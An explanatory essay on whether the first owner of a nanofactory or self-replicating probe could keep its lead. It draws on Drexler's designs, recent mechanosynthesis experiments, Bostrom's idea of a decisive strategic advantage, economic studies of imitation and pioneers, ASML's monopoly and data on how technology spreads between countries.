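# Would an early lead in nanotechnology or self-replicating probes last under market competition?

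## Nanofactories, self-replicating probes and the idea of a decisive lead

A self-replicating machine can build working copies of itself from raw materials and energy. No such machine exists outside biology, but engineers have sketched two kinds in some detail. A nanofactory would be a general-purpose factory, desktop-sized or larger, that assembles its products from molecules and can make most of its own parts. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, would be a spacecraft that uses local material at its destination to build copies of itself and send them on. Because either could multiply with little further human labour, writers on the long-term future have asked whether the first group to own one would gain power over everybody else.

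The usual course of technology suggests that other groups would soon have the same machine. New techniques undergo diffusion, spreading from their first users to others by sale, imitation, leakage or independent invention. They tend to get cheaper as they spread, often along a learning curve, a regular fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production. But diffusion might come too late to undo what the first group does during its lead time, the interval between its success with a technology and the second group's. A first-mover advantage is any benefit that comes from being first and that a later, equally able group does not get. A leader that occupied territory during the lead time may keep it even after rivals own the same machinery, but a leader whose only asset was better machinery would then lose its advantage.

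### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is the still largely hypothetical building of products by machines that place molecules with atomic precision. Most of what is now called nanotechnology concerns small particles, thin coatings and transistors instead. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea behind molecular nanotechnology in 1981 and brought it to a wide public in 1986 with his book *Engines of Creation*. His scheme depends on mechanosynthesis, in which a mechanical arm would hold a reactive fragment, bring it to one chosen spot and press until a bond formed. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, reactive molecules collide at random in a vessel.

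In the 1986 book, a device called an assembler would do this job. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compare it to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that strings amino acids into proteins by following genetic instructions. An assembler would also follow a list of instructions, but it could form several kinds of chemical bond, while the ribosome forms one. Drexler pictured a factory smaller than a cell, with conveyor belts inside and arms on the outside that would build replicas of the whole device. Freitas and Merkle quote his estimate that a million atoms would be enough for up to ten thousand moving parts. People often call this device a "universal assembler", although Drexler wrote in the 1986 book that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

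Drexler later dropped the design. The anniversary edition of his book, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), explains that tiny self-copying machines had turned out to be needlessly complex and inefficient, and that his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) had replaced them with desktop-scale factories. By his figures, a 10-kilogram nanofactory could make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less, and the main cost would be raw materials, at perhaps a dollar a kilogram. Since the products could include more nanofactories, the important number is the doubling time, which is how long a stock of these machines takes to double. *Nanosystems* puts it at under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours). All of these figures are design calculations that have not been tested by measurement.

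The change of design from small replicators to nanofactories matters a good deal to who stays ahead. The public had taken the small replicators described in 1986 for "grey goo", a swarm that eats the world and presumably belongs to nobody. A nanofactory needs prepared feedstock and a power supply, and it copies itself when its owner orders a copy. Its growth would therefore strengthen whoever ran it, and Drexler's early warning about military use concerned the same situation.

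### The dispute over feasibility

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, became Drexler's best-known critic. He argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat, because they are made of atoms themselves and too few would fit around a single reaction site, and too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger could not be released where it was needed. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His designs use reactive molecules fixed to the end of a tool, and enzymes show that molecules can guide reactions without fingers. The two men exchanged open letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler concluded that Smalley had refuted only ideas from the popular press, but he was defending his own designs.

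Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, interviewed people on several sides when it reviewed the subject in the mid-2010s, and none suggested that the letters had settled the matter. The physicist Richard Jones favoured a "soft" route through biological materials such as DNA, but doubted that it could lead to the hard, stiff machinery of *Nanosystems*. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, thought that molecular manufacturing would work only with a limited range of materials, which may not contradict Drexler, since he discusses only a limited range. The Royal Society was dismissive because it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. However, its few pages on the topic seem to address the 1986 assembler more than the later factory.

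A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed Drexler's calculations at the request of Congress. It named no specific technical flaw in them, but declined to rely on them because, it said, nobody could yet predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such a system. It recommended funding experiments. That seems the right response, because a calculation may contain no visible error and still leave out whatever would make the system fail in practice. Moriarty's own experience suggests as much. In 2008 his group set out to try mechanosynthesis on diamond, the theorists' favourite material, got a few poorly resolved images in ten months, and switched to silicon.

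### What laboratories had done by 2026

In May 2026 a team at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported that it had placed pairs of carbon atoms, one pair at a time, at chosen sites on a silicon surface. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors, and Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* notes that this connects the work to more than two decades of theory.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat sample. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, replaced the tip with a flat silicon chip and used tall molecules on the surface below as probes. Each molecule carried the pair of carbon atoms to be deposited, under a protective iodine atom. The team coated the chip with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive site. They stripped the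 iodine from a molecule with a voltage, lined the molecule up with the site, and switched the voltage off. They then brought the two surfaces together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair, until the pair bonded to the chip. The pair stayed on the chip when they separated the surfaces.

Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection applies to the moment the surfaces separate, when either the old bond between cargo and tool or the new bond between cargo and chip must break. By the team's calculations, the two differ in strength by only about one per cent. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon the carbon stayed on the chip in 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. On the hydrogen-coated, pre-patterned surface, Cowie and colleagues succeeded in 184 of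 197 attempts. Blue and colleagues also built a tool to remove silicon, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and it worked in all 163 attempts. Sticking is therefore a real problem, but chemists can design around it for these particular operations.

This work is still far from a factory. The largest carbon pattern held 18 atoms, while 10 kilograms of carbon contain about 5 × 10²⁶. Cowie and colleagues also built two short carbon chains side by side in four steps, which individually succeeded 84 to 97 per cent of the time. If failures are independent, the whole sequence works about 70 per cent of the time, whereas Drexler's calculations for a stiff molecular arm allowed for about one error in 10¹⁵ operations. The carbon work took place at 4 kelvin in ultra-high vacuum and needed a roomful of laboratory equipment. Each molecular tool delivers one cargo before the operators switch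 to a new one. The results come from the company's own preprints, and Future Timeline (2026) noted in June that the carbon-placement paper had not yet passed peer review.

No one has made an assembler, a nanofactory, or even a single moving machine part by these means, and no molecular tool has built another tool. Beyond the experiments, there are only plans. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a project to design a diamond-based nanofactory, cites a first comprehensive description of one possible route, published in 2025. In Open Philanthropy's interviews, Drexler and one other advocate thought a decade of well-funded and well-directed work might be enough for a version that could change society, while the three other experts expected it to take longer. They all agreed that, short of a secret "Manhattan Project", whose plausibility they disputed, a sudden jump to dangerous capabilities would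 be extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who was watching the field closely.

### Self-replicating probes

The theory of self-replicating machines is older than nanotechnology. In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to build another as complicated as itself. A machine that carries a full plan of itself seems to need a plan of the plan, and so on for ever. Von Neumann avoided this problem by using the plan twice. His machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a written description specifies; a copier, which duplicates any description without interpreting it; and a controller. The controller first has the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller from the description of the whole machine. It then has the copier duplicate the description and puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can now do the same. Biologists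 later found that living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it to pass it on.

Von Neumann's design showed that self-copying involves no logical contradiction. It left the engineering open, because his machine picks its parts from a ready supply, while a real machine on an asteroid would have to make them. A self-copying system's closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it can supply without outside help. Closure was the central difficulty in the lunar factory designs that a NASA study team produced around 1980. The team considered both a single unit that copies itself and a whole factory that does, and Freitas and Merkle note that Drexler's later nanotechnology designs followed the same two approaches.

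In 1980, Freitas published the first detailed design for a self-replicating probe. It would carry a "seed" factory of about 443 tonnes to another star, where the seed would take some 500 years to grow into an industrial complex able to build new probes. A more modest 2020 concept by Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein stays closer to existing technology, though neither design has been built. Their small probe would reproduce about 70 per cent of its own mass and bring microchips and other complex components from Earth, so the number of probes could grow only as fast as people shipped those parts.

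Closure also matters economically because a group whose machines could supply everything might live in autarky, without trading with others. It would then have no need to sell its technology, and selling is one of the ordinary ways technology spreads.

### When a lead is decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about artificial intelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) had already named artificial intelligence and molecular nanotechnology as breakthroughs that might give one agency a "decisive lead", which it could then use to stop others from catching up.

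Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton may be good, bad or neutral. It could be a world dictatorship, or a democratic world republic formed by consent without anyone having a technological lead. A decisive advantage is a capacity that its holder might decline to use, and a singleton is one possible result of using it. Bostrom adds that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. A leader that sent out probes it could not command might therefore be creating its own competitors.

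Even an enormous lead can fall short of domination. The industrial powers of 1910 were far ahead of most of the world, but they held one another in check. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) concluded that a power some 30 years ahead of all its rivals could have taken over the world. He later added that the original argument contained a big mistake, so the figure deserves little weight, but the example still shows that domination depends on the lead over the strongest rival, not over the average country.

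The American atomic monopoly after 1945 is a harder case. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, one person suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, and would probably not have collapsed after losing a few more cities. I think the second argument is stronger, given how few bombs there were. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps even safety from every existing and future attack. It adds that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today.

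Whether a lead in nanofactories or probes would be decisive depends on what the leader holds when the followers arrive. It may hold a design, a stock of machines, and rival resources, such as land, sunlight or an asteroid, which others cannot use while the leader holds them.

A design is the easiest part of a lead for a follower to match. The follower can steal it, imitate it or work it out independently, and can use it even while the leader does. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* describes software and knowledge of algorithms as non-rival for this reason.

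A follower needs time, materials and energy to match the leader's stock of machines, and if the leader keeps building, the follower's stock has to grow faster than the leader's.

A follower cannot match a leader's rival resources by learning; it must buy them, bargain for them, take them by force or find others as good. Bostrom's worry in 2005 was partly about such resources. He thought a state, an elite group or a single person with advanced molecular nanotechnology might use it to appropriate enormous amounts of resources.

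## How market competition erodes a technological lead, and where it fails to

In *Nanotech: Open Source or Proprietary?*, part of an online debate in 2000, Hughes imagined what would happen if a single company built the first assembler. He thought Zyvex might get there first, and that it could dominate the economy by keeping the machine to itself or licensing it to others for $10 billion and a fifth of their future profits. He hoped competition would push prices down. If molecular goods cost 5 cents a pound to make and one company charged $10, a rival could charge 15 cents and still make a large profit. Long-distance telephone rates had already fallen in this way.

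A reader called Saige replied that the owner might not care much about money, since wealth is relative and a company could gain power by keeping the machine from everyone else. In the mailing-list post *Re: Nanotech: Open Source or Proprietary*, Robert Bradbury (2000) doubted that any company could keep it for long. He argued that assemblers would be small and need no exotic material such as plutonium, and that the makers of disk drives, computer chips and atomic-force microscopes already owned much of the necessary technology. He expected many teams to be developing their own assemblers shortly after the first one appeared, either working around the patents or ignoring them.

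### The argument step by step

With some standard economics added, the case for expecting a lead to disappear runs as follows:

1. The first group sells its product well above cost, and the profit attracts rivals.
2. Imitation costs the rivals less than invention cost the first group, because they know that the product works and can study it.
3. The rivals also improve the product to win customers, so the first group must keep improving its own or lose the market.
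4. As total output grows, producers find cheaper ways to make the product.
5. Sellers undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of materials, energy and other inputs.
6. At that price almost anyone can have the technology, and owning it no longer sets the first group apart.

Economists write the learning curve as a formula:

cost = c₁ × x^(−b)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units made so far, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If a doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, then 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. After twenty doublings, or a little over a million units, the cost falls to about 1.15 per cent of its original level, so a machine that first cost $10 million would cost about $115,000.

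Real products have a price floor, which the formula omits. Bradbury corrected Hughes by pointing out that plenty of food and building material already sold for about a dollar a kilogram, which is what people expected molecular goods to cost. He also thought that manufacturing made up a fairly small part of the economy, so even very cheap goods would leave most of the economy intact at first.

A product can also become cheap while only a few firms are able to make it. Billions of people own computer chips, but only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, asked 24 firms about more than 65 innovations of the previous half-century. In chemicals and petroleum, most of the new processes had raised the smallest size at which a plant could run efficiently. Such a process can lower prices for everybody and still reduce the number of firms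 able to compete. A desktop nanofactory would lower that minimum size, which is one reason people expected it to spread. But the last step of the argument depends on people getting the machine itself, and they could get cheap goods without it.

### What imitators pay and what innovators keep

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner (1981) made the first systematic attempt to measure the cost of imitation. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they studied 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. They counted all of an imitator's costs, from applied research to building the plant and launching the product, including inventing around a patent. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. On average, imitation cost 65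 per cent as much as the original innovation and took 70 per cent as long.

Costs varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, the imitator's cost was either below 40 per cent of the innovator's or above 90 per cent, and for about one in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation. In many of those cases, long experience with related products had given the innovator know-how that patents do not disclose and outsiders could not easily get. A nanofactory might well be a similar case, since a rival could not learn the skills behind the carbon-placement experiments by examining a finished product.

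Patents gave limited protection. Rivals imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. The median patent raised the cost of imitation by 11 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent in drugs, where the effect was largest. In Mansfield's breakdown of 33 products, patents at least doubled the cost for only six.

Rivals also enter markets sooner than they used to. *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter by Lieberman and Montgomery, cites Agarwal and Gort's study of 46 major product innovations. The average time before a competitor entered the market fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

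These results suggest a lead of a few years for an ordinary commercial product. If a nanofactory took ten years to develop and a rival started from nothing on the day it appeared, copying it in 70 per cent of the original time would take seven years, although serious rivals would probably have started earlier. But Mansfield's team studied only products that were or had been on sale, so their sample cannot show how long it takes to imitate a technology whose owner sells nothing and hides the machinery.

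Even a firm that stays ahead for several years passes most of the benefit on to its customers. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, compared productivity growth with prices and profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Faster productivity growth should raise profits if innovators keep the gains from new technology, and lower prices if competition forces them to pass the gains on. He estimated that innovators capture about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and judged that this extra profit shrinks by about 20 per cent a year. Because society goes on benefiting after the extra profit has faded, innovators keep only about 2.2 per cent of the total gain.

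The 2.2 per cent figure is probably the best single piece of evidence for the diffusion argument, but it is easy to read too much into it. It is an average over the whole economy, so a few firms may have kept a far larger share. Even a small share of a huge gain is a lot of money. If nanofactories were worth $10 trillion a year to the world, 2.2 per cent would be $220 billion a year, more than Britain and France together spend on defence. Profit is also a poor measure of what an owner could do with the technology if it chose to use it for something other than profit.

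### Selling a machine that can copy itself

A nanofactory, unlike a pill, can make copies of itself, so anyone who buys one can build and sell more in competition with the original seller. Each copy takes little more than feedstock, energy and time to make.

A monopolist would have trouble keeping the price of such a machine high even if buyers could not copy it. In *Durability and Monopoly*, Ronald Coase (1972) imagined a person who owned all the land in the United States and wanted to sell part of it at a monopoly price. After the first sales, the owner would gain by selling some of the remaining land more cheaply. Buyers can foresee this, so they wait, and the high price never holds. Bradbury had assumed that an assembler company would charge the richest customers a great deal and then gradually lower the price. By Coase's reasoning, that plan works only if the rich customers are impatient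 or the seller can commit itself not to cut the price, which it can do by leasing the product, promising to buy it back at a fixed price, or making it less durable. With a self-copying machine, a promise to limit output would not be enough, because customers could increase the supply themselves.

Patents can keep a self-copying product such as seed profitable for a while, at least where fields are in plain view and courts can reach the farmers. Monsanto, an American seed company, sold soybeans with a patented resistance to weedkiller on condition that farmers did not replant seed from the harvest. Vernon Bowman, a farmer in Indiana, bought ordinary mixed soybeans from a grain elevator, planted them, sprayed them with weedkiller and saved seed from the plants that survived. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him, holding that buying a patented seed does not give the buyer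 a right to make new ones. *Corporate Cornucopia* (2006), an essay on how a company might exploit the first nanofactory, predicts that patents on nanofactories would be much less effective, because other countries and criminal organisations would ignore them and pirates would use copied machines to build new designs that no existing patent covered.

The inventor may still earn something even if buyers can copy the machine freely. Michele Boldrin and David Levine (2008), in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, point out that the first machine is scarce because every copy takes time to make. A buyer will pay for what the machine can earn and for the copies it can produce, so in a competitive market its price equals the present value of everything that it and its descendants will earn, less the cost of running and copying them.

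That sum depends on demand. If people buy 2 per cent more of what the machines produce for each 1 per cent fall in price, doubling the number of machines lowers the earnings of each by about 29 per cent but raises their combined earnings by about 41 per cent, so faster copying makes the first machine more valuable. If people buy only half a per cent more for each 1 per cent fall in price, doubling the number of machines cuts the earnings of each by three-quarters and halves the total, so faster copying makes the first machine less valuable. A nanofactory that could make almost anything would probably face the more favourable demand at first, because it could switch to new products when the markets for existing ones were saturated.

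If the first sales of a self-copying machine do not cover the cost of developing it, nobody who hopes to live by selling such machines will pay for the development, which is the usual argument for patents. If the first sales do cover the cost, the inventor becomes rich but loses control over every later copy. A lead in self-copying machines should therefore end quickly once the owner sells one outright, whatever the price.

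### When designs cost more than machines

*Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, by the economist Robin Hanson, examines how costs and market power would change if the machines did spread and manufacturing became more general and cheaper. It starts from cautious assumptions and adds to them one at a time.

If manufacturers gain only the ability to place some atoms where they want them, they can offer new products such as better sensors, but the economy works much as before. Hanson then supposes that general-purpose plants replace most specialised ones, as general-purpose computers replaced most special-purpose signal processors. This happens only if the savings from building many identical plants and switching easily between products outweigh the specialised plants' advantages in speed, energy and materials. A plant may count as general just by making most kinds of furniture. If the plants also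 become small and almost fully automatic, people can have them in or near their homes, and most of the cost of transport and factory labour disappears.

In the over-capacity scenario, local plants are so fast and cheap that they usually stand idle, as home computers do. Making one more item then costs little beyond materials, energy, waste disposal, marketing and regulation. The large costs are fixed ones, above all design, as with software and music. Suppose a design costs $100 million and each item needs $1 of materials. With a million buyers, the designer has to charge $101 to break even; with a thousand buyers, $100,001. Competition between plants cannot remove this cost. (Hanson's last scenario adds plants that copy themselves in much less than a year, and he thinks that the first group to have them might gain a large and sudden advantage.)

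Bradbury came to a similar conclusion in 2000. He expected assemblers to be plentiful and designs to be the constraint, because even a machine that can put trillions of atoms in place needs somebody to specify where they go. A follower that stole a nanofactory but had no designs could make very little with it, so the leader's advantage might consist of its library of designs and the engineers who keep adding to it.

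Copying a design is easier than training an engineer, and Hanson expected open-source design and the sharing of stolen designs to become issues. Bradbury imagined tens of thousands of people pooling their money to pay for an open design for a house or a sailboat. But sellers could resist by offering the "lifestyle packages" Hanson suggests, which would cost a customer most of their income and give access to a wide range of clothes, furniture, food and cars. Cable television companies already sell channels this way. A company with a large library of designs could offer such a package sooner than a rival with only a few, so an early leader could keep its advantage in designs even after rivals had matched its machines.

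### An owner who does not sell

All of this assumes that the machine reaches the market. Saige objected that the owner might keep every nanofactory and sell only the products. A rival could then learn from a diamond gear that somebody can make diamond gears, but not how.

Lieberman and Montgomery list the usual ways secrets get out: employees change jobs, researchers publish, engineers take products apart, and visitors tour plants. Knowledge of a manufacturing process tends to leak more slowly than knowledge of a product, but a study by Mansfield, which they cite, found that details of both tended to reach rivals within a year of the product's introduction. A secretive owner could close some of these routes, but probably not for an industry with thousands of staff.

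*Corporate Cornucopia* describes how a company that owned nanofactory technology might try to keep its lead. The company would divide its knowledge so that no employee could build a nanofactory alone. It would keep spending heavily and publicly on research after it had succeeded, so that outsiders overestimated the difficulty. This spending would also tie up many of the experts a competitor would need. The company would sell apparently modest improvements, such as better diamonds and somewhat faster computers, and keep its prices fairly low, because high profits would encourage others to develop the same technology. Customers would get cheaper goods because the owner wanted to prevent competition, so falling prices would not mean that the technology was spreading.

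The best reply to Saige is that rivals can invent the machine for themselves. Unless the owner suppresses them by force, refusing to sell it does nothing to stop them and might spur them on. A government that feared for its security would have a reason to fund its own programme even if it expected to earn nothing from it.

The strength of this reply depends on whether capable rivals exist and know what to look for. Open Philanthropy's experts doubted that anything short of a secret Manhattan Project could surprise close observers. That counts against the hidden-nanofactory plan, which works best if almost everyone thinks the technology is impossible. On the other hand, Bradbury was confident in the disk-drive and microscope makers, but none of them had built an assembler by 2026. A public success by someone else would give them a target and a budget, but they would still need time to acquire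 the missing know-how. Independent invention is likely to end a lead eventually, but neither the imitation studies nor the nanotechnology debate supports a confident estimate of when.

### Can the leader stay ahead by research and experience?

A leader might also let others compete and try to stay ahead. Economists disagree about whether an established firm has more reason than a newcomer to invest in the next invention.

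Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave a reason to expect an established firm to put less effort into invention than a newcomer. Suppose the firm earns $80 million a year from its present product and would earn $100 million from a better one. Inventing the better product would gain it only $20 million a year, while a newcomer who drove the old product off the market would gain the full $100 million. Lieberman and Montgomery describe the same reluctance among market pioneers, who may hold back improved products for fear of taking sales from their existing ones.

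In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist can have more to gain from a patent than a potential rival does. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million, and a rival with a patent on a close substitute would leave each of them with $40 million, because competition lowers prices. The patent is worth $40 million to the rival, but preventing the rival from getting it is worth $60 million to the monopolist. The monopolist should therefore be willing to spend more on the research than the rival, and it may patent the substitute without ever using it.

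The two results differ because Arrow assumes that the established firm faces no threat of someone else making the invention, while Gilbert and Newbery assume that someone else certainly will, and that a single patent is enough to shut them out. For today's manufacturers, a nanofactory looks more like Arrow's case. It would make most of their plants obsolete, so a newcomer who owned it would have as much to gain as they would have to lose. Jennifer Reinganum (1983) also showed that when the date of success is uncertain, the established firm tends to invest less, because it keeps earning the old profits until the invention arrives. Today's manufacturers are therefore unlikely to pre-empt a newcomer.

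Once the first nanofactory exists, its owner would earn more alone than in competition, and so would have the motive Gilbert and Newbery describe for using patents to keep rivals out. But rivals could develop many different designs in many countries, so no single patent would stop them all. *Corporate Cornucopia* recommends broad patents on subjects such as mechanosynthesis and self-copying machines, expecting that courts would eventually overturn some of them. It argues that even a delay of a few months could be extremely valuable. That is plausible if the owner has a use for the extra time, but a series of short delays would not amount to a permanent monopoly.

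The learning curve can also work in the leader's favour. Suppose that costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, and that the leader has made 1,024 machines before a follower makes its first. The leader's cost per machine is down to about 11 per cent of the original, so the follower starts with costs more than nine times as high. The leader could keep such a follower out for good by lowering its price a little. This assumes that experience stays inside the firm. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found that makers of memory chips learned about three times as much from a chip of their own as from a chip made by another firm. If the follower gets a third of the benefit of the leader's experience, its starting costs are only about 42 per cent higher than the leader's.

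A gap of 42 per cent is still a handicap, but a determined follower can close it. Lieberman and Montgomery report that late entrants broke into 39 chemical industries despite strong learning curves, because knowledge of the processes had spread. They also describe how Samsung kept its lead in memory chips by repeatedly being first with a new generation, earning high profits before others caught up, and spending those profits on being first with the next. Samsung needed a large injection of outside resources to get started.

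*Corporate Cornucopia* also claims that under one common kind of competition, the first firm permanently keeps the largest market share. Each firm commits to a quantity before the next one enters, and if demand is linear, each entrant sells half as much as the one before. The leader's sales never shrink in this model, but its profit does. With five firms selling, the margin over cost is a sixteenth of a monopolist's. The model also assumes that firms can't change the quantities they chose. In Hanson's over-capacity scenario, firms with idle plants can raise output at any moment, so they compete on price and even that margin disappears.

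### What has happened to market pioneers

Older studies of real markets seemed to show an advantage for the first firms to enter. In a large database of American businesses, pioneers had an average market share of 29 per cent. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, saw several faults in this evidence. The database left out firms that had failed, and it relied on firms to classify themselves, so 52 per cent claimed to be pioneers.

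Golder and Tellis traced the history of 50 product categories through articles and books written at the time, or based on writing from the time. In the 36 categories for which they could identify the first seller, 47 per cent of the pioneers had failed. The 36 pioneers' average market share, counting the failures as zero, was 10 per cent, and only four still led their market. In categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for five years. MITS was the first company to sell a personal computer, in 1975, but by the time of the study IBM, which had entered in 1981, led the market.

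The firms with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly had entered, on average, 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8 per cent of them had failed, and more than half were still leading. This suggests that commercial success depends on being ready when the product is good enough for mass sale.

The failure rate of pioneers depends partly on how the market is defined. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, although it was first with the plain-paper copier. They also cite work that found pioneers to be more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years, and less profitable afterwards. That finding is more favourable to pioneers than a 47 per cent failure rate, but the advantage still wears off.

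*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* analyzed 36 product categories and found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in categories where later firms could build on much better technology. The first nanofactory would presumably be crude, so its owner would face this danger. But the comparison with products like dishwashers and diet cola is limited, because a pioneer in frozen dinners could not use its early years to build up the rest of industry or take over scarce resources. The owner of a nanofactory might be able to, if nobody else had a working one for thirteen years.

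### Owning the standard

Competition can make a machine cheap while one company keeps control of something that every such machine needs. IBM's personal computer is the standard example. Other firms copied it within a few years, prices fell, and IBM eventually sold the business. But Microsoft owned the operating system and Intel owned the processor design, and both kept earning large profits from computers that other companies made. Hanson thinks the owners of the standards for home manufacturing plants would hold a similarly commanding position.

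Such power comes from network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as the number of users grows. A nanofactory that ran the largest library of designs would attract customers, and they would attract more designers. Being first helps, but not always. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 45 products in which network effects generally shortened the survival of pioneers, perhaps because customers wait to see which standard will win. Network effects lengthened survival for products that were more radical and more technologically advanced, a description that fits a nanofactory fairly well. A standard might therefore outlast the lead that created it. Its owner would collect fees and have some control over what people could make, although a foreign government could refuse to recognise the standard and fund its own.

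### ASML, a monopoly that has lasted

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on computer chips. Its machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second, to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines guide it through a vacuum with very smooth mirrors made by the German firm Zeiss. ASML delivered prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the technology around 2019.

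ASML's high profits have not brought in a second seller of extreme-ultraviolet chip-printing machines. Nikon and Canon, which once led the market for chip-printing machines, did not bring an extreme-ultraviolet model to market. In 2012 the three largest chipmakers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, bought shares in ASML and helped pay for its research, even though they had the most to gain from competition among suppliers. A private rival would have to spend billions before it knew whether it could sell anything, because the machines have few buyers, need many specialised parts and take well over a decade to develop. In January 2026 ASML reported sales of €32.7 billion for 2025 and forecast between €34 billion and €39 billion for 2026.

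ASML's position rests on conditions that a self-copying machine might remove. A chipmaker cannot use an ASML machine to build another, and taking one apart would not reproduce the skills of Zeiss and thousands of other suppliers. A nanofactory that could make nearly all of its own parts would not need those suppliers. But one that depended on special tool molecules or feedstock from a single company could be as hard to compete with as ASML's machines. ASML's dependence on others also limits what it can do with its monopoly. Early entrants in chip-printing failed, according to research that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, when the masks and light-sensitive coatings their machines needed were not ready. The Dutch government, under pressure from the United States, has never let ASML sell an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China.

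That ban gave China a reason to attempt what no private competitor had found worthwhile. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-backed team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government aimed to produce working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If they are right, ASML's lead over its first serious imitator will have lasted about eleven years from the start of mass production.

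## How long technological leads have lasted in the past

ASML's eleven years would be a long lead for one company, but technologies have often taken much longer to spread between countries. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted these technologies 45 years after their invention.

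That average describes a typical country. A leader has to worry about its quickest capable rival, which may get the same technology decades earlier.

### When technologies arrive

Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country first used a technology from later figures, such as the number of telephones or the tonnage of ships in use. In their model, use of a technology grows fast just after it arrives and then more slowly, so a country where growth is slowing more sharply than in another probably started later. They fitted this curve to American data and then found the starting date that best matched the figures for each of the other countries. An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), puts the arrival of steam and motor ships at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

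The estimated dates for individual countries and technologies are rough, but averages over hundreds of them are more trustworthy. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 pairs of country and technology, and discarded almost a third of these because the estimated arrival date was more than ten years before the technology was invented. The curve also fits Japanese shipping badly, because the Second World War destroyed nearly all of the country's merchant fleet.

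They also show that the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption fell by about 4.3 years for each decade later that it was invented. The lag fell at almost the same pace before and after 1950, so neither computers nor post-war globalisation started the trend. In 2026, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to mobile networks, electric cars, and wind and solar power. Their paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, reports an average lag of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The lag was 117 years for spinning machinery, 51 for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer and 6 for the internet.

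The acceleration is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it. Data that end in 2023 cannot include a 40-year lag for a mobile network introduced in 2009, and a country that still lacks a technology has no curve to measure. Solar power is an exception to this pattern, with an average lag of 56 years. Its lag is counted from 1954, when Bell Labs made the first silicon solar cell, but solar electricity cost too much for ordinary use for decades after that. For part of the measured lag, therefore, nobody had a version worth copying, and the inventor's country had no lead.

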